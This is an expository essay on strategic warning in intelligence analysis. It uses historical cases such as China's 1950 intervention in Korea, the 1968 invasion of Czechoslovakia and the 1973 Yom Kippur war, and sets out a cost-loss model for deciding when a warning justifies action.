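# Burden of proof and asymmetric error costs in strategic warning

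## What a strategic warning is and the two ways it can be wrong

Strategic warning is a judgment that hostile action is likely or possible, given early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Military attack is the central case, but governments also expect their intelligence services to warn of revolutions, terrorism and oil crises. The famous examples are mostly failures: the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, the North Korean attack on South Korea in June 1950, and the Tet offensive in Vietnam in 1968. Successes leave less evidence. Cynthia Grabo observed in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a government can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster, because a disaster that doesn't happen attracts no attention.

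Grabo worked on warning for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, and later writers still start from her definitions, even if only to dispute them. She distinguishes strategic warning from *tactical warning*, by which a commander learns that an attack is under way, or so near that the attacking forces are moving or can't be recalled. Radar can provide tactical warning, and Euan Davis's essay *A Watchman for All Seasons* gives the older example of Paul Revere's ride in April 1775. Tactical warning gives soldiers time to man their posts, but leaves almost no time to move forces or for a government to deliberate. Strategic warning leaves time for both, and at best enough to make the attacker drop the plan.

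A strategic warning need not include a date. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, the public version of a classified textbook from the early 1970s, treats the probability of an attack and its imminence as separate judgments. Analysts may be able to judge an attack probable months ahead, or only at the last moment. The line between strategic and tactical warning is blurred. Grabo asks whether a warning early in the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical, and doesn't answer. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that some writers put strategic warning at six months to two years and tactical warning at days to weeks, while others define the terms by the recipient's seniority instead of by time. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, argues for dropping both terms. For questions of proof, the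 important distinction is whether leaders still have time to choose what to do.

That far ahead, analysts have only *indications*, which are observed developments that suggest, without proving, that an adversary is preparing to act. An indication may be a call-up of reservists, a diplomatic note, an agent's report, or something missing from its usual place. Thomas Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, imagined embassy staff in Moscow noticing closed subway stations and absent fire engines, which together might point to late civil defense preparations. Analysts list in advance the steps an enemy would have to take before a war and call each step an *indicator*. Evidence that the enemy has taken the step is an indication.

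Even many indications of an attack may fall short of proof. The US intelligence agencies explained why in the National Intelligence Estimate *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961). A country that readies its forces may intend to attack, to threaten, to deter, or to be able to retaliate, and the agencies knew of virtually no preparation, or combination of preparations, that would show which. What counts as unusual also changes over time. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet navy did not keep a surface squadron in the Mediterranean year-round. Soon afterwards, Davis noted, it always had one there, so the squadron's presence was no longer unusual.

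### The Watch Committee, 1950 to 1975

American officials made indicator lists before they had a permanent body to review them. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of the book *The Next War*, British analysts shared a checklist after the communist coup in Prague in early 1948. The Americans drew up a longer list of 112 items, which the British cut to 81. In early 1949 the State Department proposed a joint committee to consider Soviet intentions for war, but the CIA resisted because it saw this as its own job. Officials were still negotiating a charter when North Korean tanks crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950.

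The attack sped things up, and within weeks, Grabo recalled, an interagency committee was meeting weekly. On 7 December 1950, eleven days after China launched its major offensive in Korea, the government's intelligence chiefs agreed to have a single Watch Committee. The Department of the Army's *Watch Committee Terms of Reference* (1950) required members to collect, weigh and report indications that the Soviet Union or its communist allies intended hostile action. The FBI and the Atomic Energy Commission had seats alongside the CIA, the State Department and the armed services.

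In 1954 the government set up a National Indications Center, which gave the committee a full-time staff. Patton described the committee's weekly routine. The staff circulated an agenda on Monday, each agency held a preparatory meeting on Tuesday, and on Wednesday morning the committee met for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. The printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis the committee could work faster, and it sometimes got a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after its members were called to meet.

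Meanwhile, the time available for warning was shrinking. In 1954, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, US agencies expected at least thirty days' notice, and perhaps six months', of a full-scale Soviet attack that followed mobilization. They feared that by 1957 they might get only a few hours. In the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate, they put the odds of detecting a massive bomber attack in time at better than even, but saw virtually no chance of advance warning of an attack with ground-launched ballistic missiles.

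On 3 March 1975 the government replaced the committee with a special assistant to the Director of Central Intelligence and a staff of ten analysts. According to the internal memorandum *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), one complaint behind the change was the old system's "least common denominator" approach. The new staff would consult the agencies but could put forward its own interpretation. The committee's 1950 rules had allowed members to print their disagreements. But when a committee prefers wording everyone can accept, its most doubtful member determines how much evidence a warning needs, which raises the standard of proof even though no one decided to raise it.

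### Four outcomes

Analysts either warn or stay quiet, and an attack is either coming or not.

| | An attack is coming | No attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts warn** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Analysts do not warn** | Missed attack | Correct silence |

Given the same evidence, an analyst who warns on weaker signs will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms than one who waits for stronger signs. Only better evidence, or a better interpretation of it, can reduce both kinds of error.

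Real cases are harder to sort than the table suggests. Davis recalled that analysts warned about North Korea repeatedly in the year before June 1950, while troop activity north of the border kept turning out to be preparation for maneuvers. Those warnings were false alarms about the following weeks but correct about the following year, so a warning can't be scored without a time window. It can even be unclear whether anyone warned at all. The CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* describes that question, as it applies to June 1950, as the most persistent controversy over the agency's part in the war.

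A warning can also change what the adversary does. A government that believes one may put its forces on alert, and the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate said that such a step might lead the Soviet Union to change its mind. If that happens, no attack comes, and from outside the warning looks just like a false alarm. The columns of the table therefore have to refer to what the adversary would have done if nobody had reacted. People at the time seldom know this, though historians can sometimes find it out later.

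### Burden of proof, standard of proof and action threshold

Arguments about whether a warning was justified tend to confuse three questions: who has to make the case, how strong the case has to be, and how likely an attack must be before a response is worth making. The first two are distinct in a criminal trial. The *burden of proof* determines which side must make its case and loses if it fails to. The prosecution carries it, so the defense can say nothing and still win. The *standard of proof* is how strong the case must be to meet that burden, which in criminal trials is beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the person who brings the claim also carries the burden, but the standard is much lower, since they need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

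The *action threshold* has nothing to do with rules of argument. It is the probability of attack above which a given response is worth its cost, and it depends on what the response costs and how much harm it would prevent. Canceling leave at an air base might pay at a 5 percent chance of attack, and general mobilization only at 60 percent. (The figures are invented, but the gap between a cheap precaution and an expensive one is real.)

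An organization gets into trouble when it demands more certainty to pass a warning on than it needs to justify acting on it. Suppose that dispersing a bomber force is worthwhile once the chance of attack reaches 10 percent, and that analysts put the chance at 30 percent. If their superiors forward only warnings that are more likely right than wrong, the bombers stay bunched on the runway. Nobody has misread the evidence, but the superiors have required a probability above 50 percent when 10 percent was enough to justify dispersal, the one useful step the commander could take.

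Analysts can lighten their burden of proof by claiming that an attack is probable to some degree, not that it is certain. They may be unable to establish that an attack is coming, yet able to defend against every objection the claim that there is at least a one in ten chance of it. The agencies took roughly this position in the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate. They judged probability and ruled out certainty, but accepted that they still had to show as much of their evidence as possible, including alternative interpretations.

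In a criminal court, the defendant goes free if the jurors remain unsure. This is tolerable because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, and because the crime is in the past, so it gets no worse while the court waits for witnesses. When an army masses on a border, however, analysts must judge a decision that the other side may not have finished making, and waiting for more evidence uses up the time in which a warning would be useful. Grabo pointed out that nobody could have proved in the last week of August 1939 that war was imminent in Europe, although nearly everyone could see that it was.

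Grabo herself compared warning to a courtroom trial, listing reasons why a mass of evidence may still fail to persuade a jury. For example, the evidence may be largely circumstantial, the defendant may have a decent reputation and have never done such a thing before, or there may be no clear motive. These are respectable grounds for acquittal, but an attacker who wants surprise will try to create the same impression.

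A whole government could not reverse the default and assume that an attack is coming until somebody shows that it isn't. No adversary could ever prove itself harmless, so the government would have to stay mobilized permanently, which is ruinous and may itself frighten the other side into war. Patton wanted only a small group of officers to reverse the default. Their working hypothesis would be that the Soviet Union was looking for a good moment to attack by surprise, and they would treat every military exercise as a possible deployment or rehearsal. He had considered training the whole intelligence service to think this way, but worried that it would produce alarmist reporting. Under his arrangement, the officers searching for evidence would assume an attack was coming, but the government would not assume so when deciding whether to act, which seems about right. The decision to act doesn't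 need a single default either, because a government has more than two options. The 1961 National Intelligence Estimate named diplomatic moves, successive stages of alert and special intelligence collection as steps that a warning short of certainty might justify.

### The decision to warn and the decision to respond

Analysts decide whether to warn, but someone else decides how to respond. Grabo's example is the Chinese intervention in Korea. On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if US and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. When President Truman met General MacArthur, the commander in Korea, on Wake Island on 15 October, both believed intervention was unlikely. Chinese troops appeared in Korea about 26 October. Grabo considers the interagency committee's judgment of 15 November a substantial warning of major intervention,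 though not as clear or forceful as it might have been. When the Chinese offensive came on 26 November, nobody had halted the advance toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, or prepared defenses even as a precaution.

Grabo was on the committee's staff for its whole existence, so she had some interest in placing the failure further up the chain. But the missing orders are on record, whatever one makes of the 15 November judgment. If she is right about that judgment, the analysts warned correctly and the army still suffered a missed attack. The table of outcomes therefore applies separately to the warning and to the response. Even an attack already under way does not guarantee a response. Davis recalled that Japanese aircraft caught American planes parked wing-tip to wing-tip at Clark Field in the Philippines some nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began.

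Analysts should usually warn at a lower probability than the one at which leaders should take expensive or risky action. A warning takes some of a leader's attention and, if wrong, some of the analyst's credibility. A response can cost a great deal of money or provoke a war that the other side had not yet decided to fight. Patton recommended a series of warnings, beginning with perhaps little more than a sense of unease, then a statement that hostilities may be imminent if certain further things happen, and finally an unconditional warning of attack. Analysts who wait until they are sure enough to justify mobilization deprive the leader of the smaller steps that were worth taking earlier.

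Writers on warning disagree about whether a warning has succeeded when the leader hears it and does nothing. Grabo holds that the intelligence effort has then been in vain. Under the Pentagon's handbook on warning, as Proctor reports, a successful warning enables a decision, which may be a decision not to act. Proctor sees a difficulty in the stricter view, because analysts who must produce action to succeed become advocates of a policy, which Western intelligence services traditionally avoid. He cites a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former national security adviser: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." The handbook's view fits better with separate thresholds for warning and for acting. If a leader learns that the chance of attack is one in ten, and the only possible response is worthwhile only when the chance is at least one in three, the warning was good and the leader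 is right not to act.

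## Why warners are told they need not prove an attack is coming

A leader who may have to mobilize an army wants a yes or no from the intelligence services on whether an attack is coming. American warning analysts came to hold that they could seldom honestly give either answer and should not have to. Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* makes the fullest case for this view. She joined Army intelligence from the University of Chicago soon after Pearl Harbor, specialized in strategic warning from 1949, and wrote the book to train other analysts and their supervisors. Her arguments for the doctrine are scattered through the book, and some are much better than others.

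The simplest reason is that an attack depends on what people decide to do, and nobody can prove that a government will give an order it is still free to withhold. Even the attacker's own plans are not proof, because dates often change. Grabo's *Strategic Warning* cites a count by Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, of 162 operations with a set date. About 44 percent started late and 5 percent early. Hitler reportedly postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times before May 1940, and the Dutch learned of nearly every date from Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence. His warnings were about the best evidence a spy can supply, but no attack came until the last date.

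This argument shows that warners can't be certain an attack is coming, but it doesn't establish how strong their evidence should be. Nobody can prove that a borrower will default either, yet banks still ask for evidence about the risk.

Grabo's argument about time is stronger. She calls a warning a hypothesis that can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late." She argues that the evidence often gets thinner as an attack approaches, so waiting may not help. An army moves its divisions and builds up its supplies weeks in advance, when others can see it happening. After that it has only to hold staff conferences, hand out ammunition and issue the final order, which outsiders seldom detect in time. American intelligence agencies once believed that the evidence would improve closer to the attack, and in a 1966 national estimate they expected to recognize a probable Soviet attack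 only a few hours ahead, if at all.

Her best example is Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet Union and its allies had most of their invasion force in place by 1 August, and US intelligence made its firmest judgments then. When Moscow instead reached a shaky political agreement with the Czechoslovak government, the analysts relaxed, although more Soviet troops were still arriving in Poland. The agencies reported that the Soviet Union could invade but put off judging whether it would, apparently expecting clearer evidence if an invasion was close. The troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August, and most of the last-minute indications reached Washington too late to be useful. In a later national estimate, US intelligence dropped the assumption that the final hours would bring the best evidence.

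Grabo's cases show that an analyst who waits for proof may never get it. She calls the cases representative, but they are all attacks that took place, so they can't show how often a buildup followed by a lull ends without an attack.

Grabo also tells analysts to presume that an adversary will try to surprise them. On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin. Western analysts had carefully studied the available indications, which pointed instead to the closing of access to Berlin from the rest of East Germany. They had trusted their sources in East Berlin, which they considered their best in the communist world. Grabo concludes that analysts usually see only a small part of what is going on, so they shouldn't assume that little is happening when they find little, or settle for the least worrying explanation of an odd event.

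The presumption guides how analysts search and what they keep on file, but they still have to judge what the evidence means. People often take it as permission to assume the worst. In 1987 Grabo called that reading "totally erroneous," because analysts who always gave the worst interpretation would lose all credibility.

A remote danger may also deserve action if its consequences would be serious enough. Grabo compares a forecast of even odds that a country will finish a new road to its border within a year with a forecast of even odds that it will attack within a year. The probabilities are the same, but only the second forecast should worry a leader. She later applied the point to low odds, writing that commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet if analysts had put even a 10 percent chance on a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941.

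Here she moves from what analysts can know to what leaders should do, but she doesn't explain how to decide when a chance of attack is too small to act on. Dispersing a fleet is also a convenient example for her argument because it is easy to do. In the same 1987 essay, she accepts that leaders may have compelling reasons to hold back from large-scale mobilization.

Her argument also contains a tension. She observes that agencies weigh evidence and choose words more carefully when the danger is grave, and she approves. This does no harm if it means rechecking the evidence, but if it means saying less until the case is stronger, the worst dangers have to meet the highest standard of proof, which is the opposite of what she wants.

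Finally, Grabo reports that most professional warning analysts would rather alert leaders several times in error than stay silent before a real attack. They say they would rather have wrongly predicted Chinese intervention in Korea than have contributed, even indirectly, to the disaster that followed. These analysts don't have to pay for the mobilization, however. Grabo also puts no number on "several", and the acceptable number must depend on the consequences of each false alarm and whether leaders still listen after repeated ones.

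### What the analyst still has to do

Analysts need not prove an attack is coming before they warn of one, but Grabo insists above all on exhaustive research. After every great warning crisis, she writes, investigators have found relevant facts that agencies already held but nobody had considered. In 1968 so much material came in about Czechoslovakia that several important indications apparently never reached senior officials. She tells analysts to review weeks and months of reports, and to distrust anyone, however senior, who gives an opinion without having done so.

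Analysts also have to reach a judgment. Grabo imagines heavy military activity on the border between Country X and Country Y. Analysts will easily agree that it deserves watching. They will agree less about whether X is mobilizing or only holding an exercise, and least of all about whether X means to attack, which is what a leader most needs to know. A committee can avoid the argument by reporting that activity remains high and the situation tense. Nobody can call this wrong, but it is of little use, and a leader who reads it may reasonably assume there is still plenty of time.

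She is nearly as critical of analysts who argue at length that an attack is unlikely and then add that they "cannot totally discount" one. Nothing can be totally discounted, so the phrase mostly protects the writer. She makes an exception for the gravest dangers. If intelligence agencies wrote that they could not discount a nuclear attack on the United States within a month, the sentence would be alarming however they qualified it. Otherwise, she wants analysts to say how likely the attack is and to repeat it until the leader has clearly understood.

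### Korea, October and November 1950

Grabo illustrates these principles with the Chinese intervention in Korea. As Rose (2001) points out in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, it was the second time in four months that American leaders were caught by surprise there. According to Ovodenko (2007), historians have long established that officials had received numerous intelligence reports and a succession of verbal warnings that China might enter the war.

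*Study of CIA Reporting on Chinese Communist Intervention in the Korean War* (CIA, 1955) reviews the agency's own record. On 8 September 1950 the CIA reported that some 400,000 Chinese troops were near the Korean border or moving toward it. It thought China was well able to intervene but more likely to send "volunteers" to fill out North Korean units. On 12 October, five days after UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, all the intelligence agencies agreed that there were "no convincing indications" that China intended full-scale intervention, and that it was not probable in 1950 unless the Soviet Union had decided on global war. They added that, from a military standpoint, the best time to intervene had passed (excerpt reprinted by Teaching American History).

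Three days later, on Wake Island, President Truman asked General MacArthur about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference. "Very little," MacArthur answered, according to *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (Bradley, 1950), a record compiled from the notes of the visitors from Washington. MacArthur put 300,000 Chinese soldiers in Manchuria but thought only 50,000 or 60,000 could cross the Yalu River. He said they had no air force to protect them and would be slaughtered if they tried to reach Pyongyang. He expected formal resistance throughout Korea to end by Thanksgiving. The record shows no follow-up question about his assessment before the discussion turned to war criminals.

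The interagency warning committee was also wrong. Grabo recalls that in the week before the first contact with Chinese forces, the committee reported an increasing probability that China had decided against open intervention. The North Koreans were collapsing, and intervention seemed to make less sense the longer China waited.

Around 26 October, South Korean divisions ran into strong Chinese units, which nearly destroyed a regiment that had pushed ahead to the Yalu. On the night of 1 November, a full Chinese division attacked the US 8th Cavalry Regiment, according to Korean War Online's *Korean Service*. UN forces also captured Chinese soldiers, but MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, dismissed them as a few experts or advisers, according to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*.

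Washington accepted more of the evidence than Willoughby did. In *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea*, a CIA estimate dated 8 November 1950, the intelligence agencies put 30,000 to 40,000 Chinese troops in Korea and 700,000 in Manchuria. They judged that China could force UN troops to retreat with a powerful assault, and that it was still free to choose what to do. They were less sure of China's aims, but inferred from the way the Chinese had fought so far that this was a limited operation to stop the UN advance and keep a communist government on Korean soil.

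Grabo counts the committee's judgment of 15 November as a warning, but the CIA historians were less satisfied with what their own agency wrote that day. They say the agency implicitly conceded that China had intervened, but let readers infer that the intervention would not become dangerous. On 24 November the agency expected China to hold its ground in North Korea while trying to get UN forces out by intimidation and diplomacy. China attacked in force on 26 November, and within a month the UN armies were back south of the 38th parallel.

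More proof would probably have added little. More prisoners would have confirmed that Chinese soldiers were in Korea, which Washington already believed. A better count would have helped, since the agencies underestimated the size of the Chinese force. But proving what China intended would have required something like its orders, and Grabo admits that even afterwards nobody could be sure when China made its decision or why the offensive came so late. A later reconstruction using evidence available at the time put the odds of major intervention at three to one by mid-November.

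Commanders could prepare defensive positions without knowing China's intentions, as long as they knew that China could drive them back and might choose to. The agencies had stated both points in writing on 8 November. Halting the advance altogether was a harder decision because it meant giving up, at least for a while, a victory that seemed weeks away.

But Korea supports Grabo's doctrine less clearly than she suggests. The CIA historians concluded that the agency had made leaders fully aware of the danger, but in a tone that suggested it would not materialize. They blamed the analysts' mistaken theory that China could not play a decisive part in the war without starting a world war, which the analysts thought Moscow did not want. China had also held back when UN forces landed at Inchon in September and crossed the parallel in October, and the analysts seem to have taken this as a sign that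 it would stay out. Analysts who hold such a theory can stop demanding proof and still report that an attack is unlikely. Grabo's argument about consequences would have been more useful in November 1950 than her argument about proof, because defenses were worth preparing even if the chance of a major attack was fairly low.

### Who has to prove what

The doctrine does not remove the warner's burden of proof. Grabo gives analysts five questions to answer:

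1. Are the adversary's leaders committed to the objective?
2. Could they achieve it by force?
3. Do they have the forces to do so, or has their buildup reached the scale that their own doctrine requires for an attack?
4. Have they run out of political options?
5. Is the risk low, or at least tolerable to them?

If the answer to all five questions is yes and the leaders are behaving rationally, an attack is probable. An analyst who can't make a reasonable case for those answers has not justified a warning of probable attack, though a smaller chance of attack may still be worth reporting.

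Grabo shows how far the standard of proof can fall by comparing warning analysts with the specialists who track enemy units. The specialists wanted to identify each unit before they accepted that it existed or had moved. The first two North Vietnamese regiments to enter South Vietnam arrived in the winter of 1964–65, and the specialists took ten months to accept that they were there. A warning analyst treats the activity of identifiable units as a minimum, and infers that if one unit near the front has issued its ammunition, others probably have too. Both kinds of analyst need evidence, but the warning analyst will generalize from a sample. Grabo admits that such conclusions are tentative, and that analysts argue fiercely about how large the sample has to be.

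The burden of proof does shift to the skeptic for individual reports. A warning analyst keeps a strange report on file until someone shows that it is false or gives a satisfactory innocent explanation. Grabo had watched skeptics undo a warning by finding a separate harmless explanation, however implausible, for every indication, and she points out that people can find one for almost any indication if they look hard enough. Holding skeptics to a higher standard does little harm when the only question is whether to keep a report. She doesn't extend the rule to the conclusion that an attack is coming.

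Even so, a leader has reason to question reassurance. Intelligence agencies regularly report that the situation in some country is normal, and Grabo estimates that this is true about 95 percent of the time. The agencies would therefore usually be right even if they had no current information. A leader can infer very little from their good record about whether they would notice a change. The leader can fairly ask them what they would expect to see if an attack were being prepared, and whether they would be able to see it.

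### Can a warning be wrong?

A doctrine like this can make warnings impossible to refute. If analysts presume concealment, both a lack of evidence and a lull fit their warning. They can say that an innocent explanation may be a cover story, and that the enemy has postponed the attack if the expected date passes quietly. Grabo almost invites this objection when she writes that warning is not "a refutable hypothesis." She also reports a common complaint that warning analysts treat every unusual event as ominous and connected to all the others. She grants that the complaint is fair when analysts include everything they can find.

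Grabo's defense is that after a crisis, more of the information nearly always proves relevant than most people had thought. This defense is weak because governments investigate attacks that happened, and few people go back to count the strange reports that no attack followed. Grabo also noticed that investigators tend to give an indication credit simply because it arrived.

Grabo's own practice offers a better answer. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, many officials feared that Romania would be next, and one senior intelligence official wanted to take the worst-case view. But there was almost no Soviet buildup on the Romanian border, and no sign of troops moving into Bulgaria. Warning analysts tried to calm people down, and they could do so because they had a view about what an invasion would require. Grabo advises analysts to watch the enemy's forces above all, because an enemy can plant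 rumors but still has to attack with real troops. By the same reasoning, if the troops go home, analysts should lower their estimate of the chance of an attack.

Giving a forecast a time limit helps too. In the first week of October 1969, the American warning committee forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in Laos. It repeated the forecast for eight weeks and then dropped it, Grabo recalls, because readers had begun to question it when no attack came. The committee renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive began in mid-February. North Vietnam usually attacked in Laos during the dry season, from November to May. If the committee had forecast an offensive before the end of May, eight quiet weeks would have counted only slightly against the forecast, and reaching June without an offensive would have proved it wrong.

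An analyst who gives an attack a 30 percent chance can't be shown to be wrong when nothing happens, but a long record of such estimates can be checked. If attacks follow only one in twenty of the warnings that an analyst put at 50 percent, the analyst is overestimating the danger, even if there is an excuse for each false alarm. Such a record builds up slowly because wars are rare, and warnings that prevented an attack distort it.

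Reassuring judgments can be just as hard to refute, and in 1950 the CIA kept adjusting one to fit the evidence. When Chinese troops gathered near the border, the agency expected China to send volunteers. When they entered Korea, it thought China mainly wanted a protective strip south of the Yalu, where there were important power stations. After they had fought in large numbers, it expected both sides to build up their forces over the winter. Each adjustment was plausible on its own. But if the agency had listed in early October what would show it was wrong, the list would surely have included Chinese divisions fighting in Korea.

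## How the costs of the two errors set the point at which to act

UN commanders in Korea had reason to prepare defenses in November 1950 even if a major Chinese attack was fairly unlikely. The lowest probability of attack at which preparing is worthwhile, the action threshold p*, depends on three quantities: the cost of the response (C), the loss if an attack finds the victim unprepared (L), and the share of that loss the response would avoid (q). Rough figures for these are enough to estimate p*.

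Let p be the chance of an attack. A government that does nothing has an expected loss of p × L, which is what it would lose on average over many situations like this one. A government that responds pays C whether or not the attack comes. If the attack does come, the government also loses whatever the response failed to save, so its expected loss is C + p × (1 − q) × L. Responding is better when

C + p(1 − q)L < pL

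Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves C < pqL, which means that the response costs less than it saves on average. Dividing by qL gives the threshold:

p* = C / (qL)

Suppose an alert costs 1 and an attack on unprepared forces costs 100, in the same units, such as billions of dollars. If the alert would avoid half the loss from an attack, it saves 50 when an attack comes, so it is worth ordering when the chance of attack is above 1 in 50, or 2 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the average cost is 5 without the alert and 3.5 with it, including the losses it can't prevent. At a 1 percent chance, the average cost is 1 without the alert and 1.5 with it.

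Changing one figure at a time shows what moves the threshold.

| | C | L | q | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Response costs half as much | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Loss is twice as large | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Response costs ten times as much | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Response avoids little of the loss | 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Response avoids almost none of it | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 100% |

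People who argue for an alert because an attack would be terrible tend to forget q. In the last row the attack is just as terrible, but the alert costs as much as it could save, so it would break even only if the attack were certain. However, q should include any chance that the alert deters the attacker. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, and the alert otherwise halves the loss, q rises to 0.6 and the threshold falls to about 1.7 percent.

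Comparing the two errors directly gives the same rule. In the starting example, a needless alert wastes 1. A missed attack leaves the government 49 worse off than if it had issued the alert, which would have saved 50 and cost 1. Missing an attack is therefore 49 times as bad as issuing a needless alert, so the threshold is 1 in 50.

### When an alert can start a war

So far the sum assumes that the alert can't make an attack more likely. That is true of hurricanes but often false of governments. Suppose the alert has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that would not otherwise have come, and that this war would also cost 100. An alert can't provoke a war that is already coming, so the added expected cost is (1 − p) × 0.01 × 100, or simply 1 − p. The alert is now worthwhile when

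1 + (1 − p) < 50p

which is true when p is above 2/51, or about 3.9 percent. With r for the chance of provocation, the general formula is

p* = (C + rL) / (qL + rL)

A 1 percent chance that alerting forces provokes a war nearly doubles the threshold for acting. A 10 percent chance raises it to about 18 percent. If the alerted forces would halve the cost of the war they provoked, the threshold in the 1 percent case would be only about 3 percent.

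In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational governments could be driven to war by each one's fear of what the other fears. In his simplest model, they could not. If both know the chance that the other will attack irrationally, either that chance is high enough to make one of them strike or it isn't, and their fear of each other's fear doesn't change the outcome.

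The result changes once warning systems can make mistakes. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagined a system that might mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more reason to demand less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the danger may settle at a new level or keep rising as each side reacts to the other.

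Schelling's model is about false alarms that set off an actual attack, so it fits missiles ready to launch on short notice better than reservists reporting to barracks. According to Good Authority's *The Ukraine crisis is now a nuclear crisis*, raising the alert status of nuclear weapons inherently makes their use more likely. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes a US Nuclear Posture Review for assuming a threat of surprise attack without weighing it against the risk that forces trained for prompt launch would fire when they shouldn't.

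A leader can also give too much weight to the risk of provocation. By one count, Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings of the German invasion in 1940 and 1941. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, writes that if Stalin used this intelligence at all, he used it to avoid anything that might look like a provocation. He even let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory. The historian Ziemke recounts that on the night of 21 June 1941, Stalin's generals told him a German deserter had said the attack would begin the next morning. They had drafted an order to man the border positions. Stalin suspected that the Germans had sent the deserter to provoke that reaction, and he issued a warning about "provocative actions" instead.

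On the invented figures above, a leader who thought an attack as likely as not would have to see a 48 percent chance that manning the border positions would provoke an avoidable war before it made sense to leave them unmanned. Stalin's larger mistake was probably his estimate of p, since he was convinced that Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain. But the two estimates are connected, because the more likely an attack already is, the fewer cases remain in which restraint could have kept the peace.

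### Waiting for better evidence

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a leader can often wait a day and decide with better information.

Even when the chance of attack is above the threshold of 2 percent, the leader may be right to wait for more information. Suppose that, in the starting example without provocation, analysts put the chance of attack at 3 percent. A report due tomorrow will look alarming 90 percent of the time if an attack is coming, and 10 percent of the time if none is. An alarming report would raise the chance of attack to about 22 percent, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 0.3 percent. Ordering the alert today has an expected cost of 2.5, while waiting and ordering it only if the report is alarming has an expected cost of about 1.8. This assumes that the attack is not due before the report arrives and that an alert tomorrow would work as well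 as one today. By waiting, the leader avoids most needless alerts but accepts a small risk that the report is wrongly reassuring.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as a later response becomes less effective. In this example, an alert ordered tomorrow would avoid 50 percent of the loss. If it would avoid less than about 23 percent, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. If it would be useless, waiting would cost 3 on average, the same as doing nothing.

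*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) considers the organizer of an outdoor event on Saturday, who can cancel on Thursday or wait for Friday's forecast. Canceling on Thursday is cheap, canceling on Friday costs more, and bad weather on the day costs most. Thursday's decision depends on the current chance of bad weather and on two other probabilities: how likely Friday's forecast is to be bad enough to justify canceling, and how likely bad weather is after a Friday forecast that seemed good enough to go ahead. In tests on artificial temperature forecasts, a method that used these two probabilities led to better decisions than three simpler methods.

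Hurricane planners face this choice. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, observed that the usual single calculation of costs and losses leaves out the value of waiting for the next forecast. But moving a large population takes time, and officials who must decide early have to use poor forecasts. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimated that if officials accept no more than a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76 percent of their evacuations will be unnecessary. Letting officials in major population centers decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* likewise found that people who need less time to prepare can base their decisions on substantially better forecasts. A country that can mobilize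 faster gains in the same way, even if its intelligence gathering does not improve.

Israel had little of this freedom in 1973. Reservists made up 80 percent of its army, and according to Brookings' *Enigma*, its planners counted on at least two days' warning to call them up and get them to the front. At 3:50 a.m. on 6 October, an aide woke Prime Minister Golda Meir with a message from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts that in a fuller report a few hours later, the source put the chance of the plan going ahead at 99 percent. The attack began at about 2 p.m., some ten hours after the first message. Leaders rarely get better evidence than this, but it came too late to give the army the two days it needed.

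INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes how the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines on 5 October, although the head of military intelligence rated the likelihood of war as extremely low. That was sensible because these steps would have done fairly little harm if no war had come, but the regular army struggled to hold until the reserves arrived. The last useful moment to decide on calling up the reserves had passed by 4 October.

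A leader who waits until mobilization takes longer than the time left has decided not to mobilize in time. If the leader has three days' warning and needs two to mobilize, one day is left to gather better evidence. After that, the leader must make the comparison with p* using whatever evidence is available. Waiting even that one day is worthwhile only if the evidence is likely to improve, and Grabo's account of Czechoslovakia gives reason to doubt that it will. The leader may also be able to gain more time, perhaps by calling up the transport units first so that everyone else can follow faster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed something similar for environmental harms in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), arguing that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

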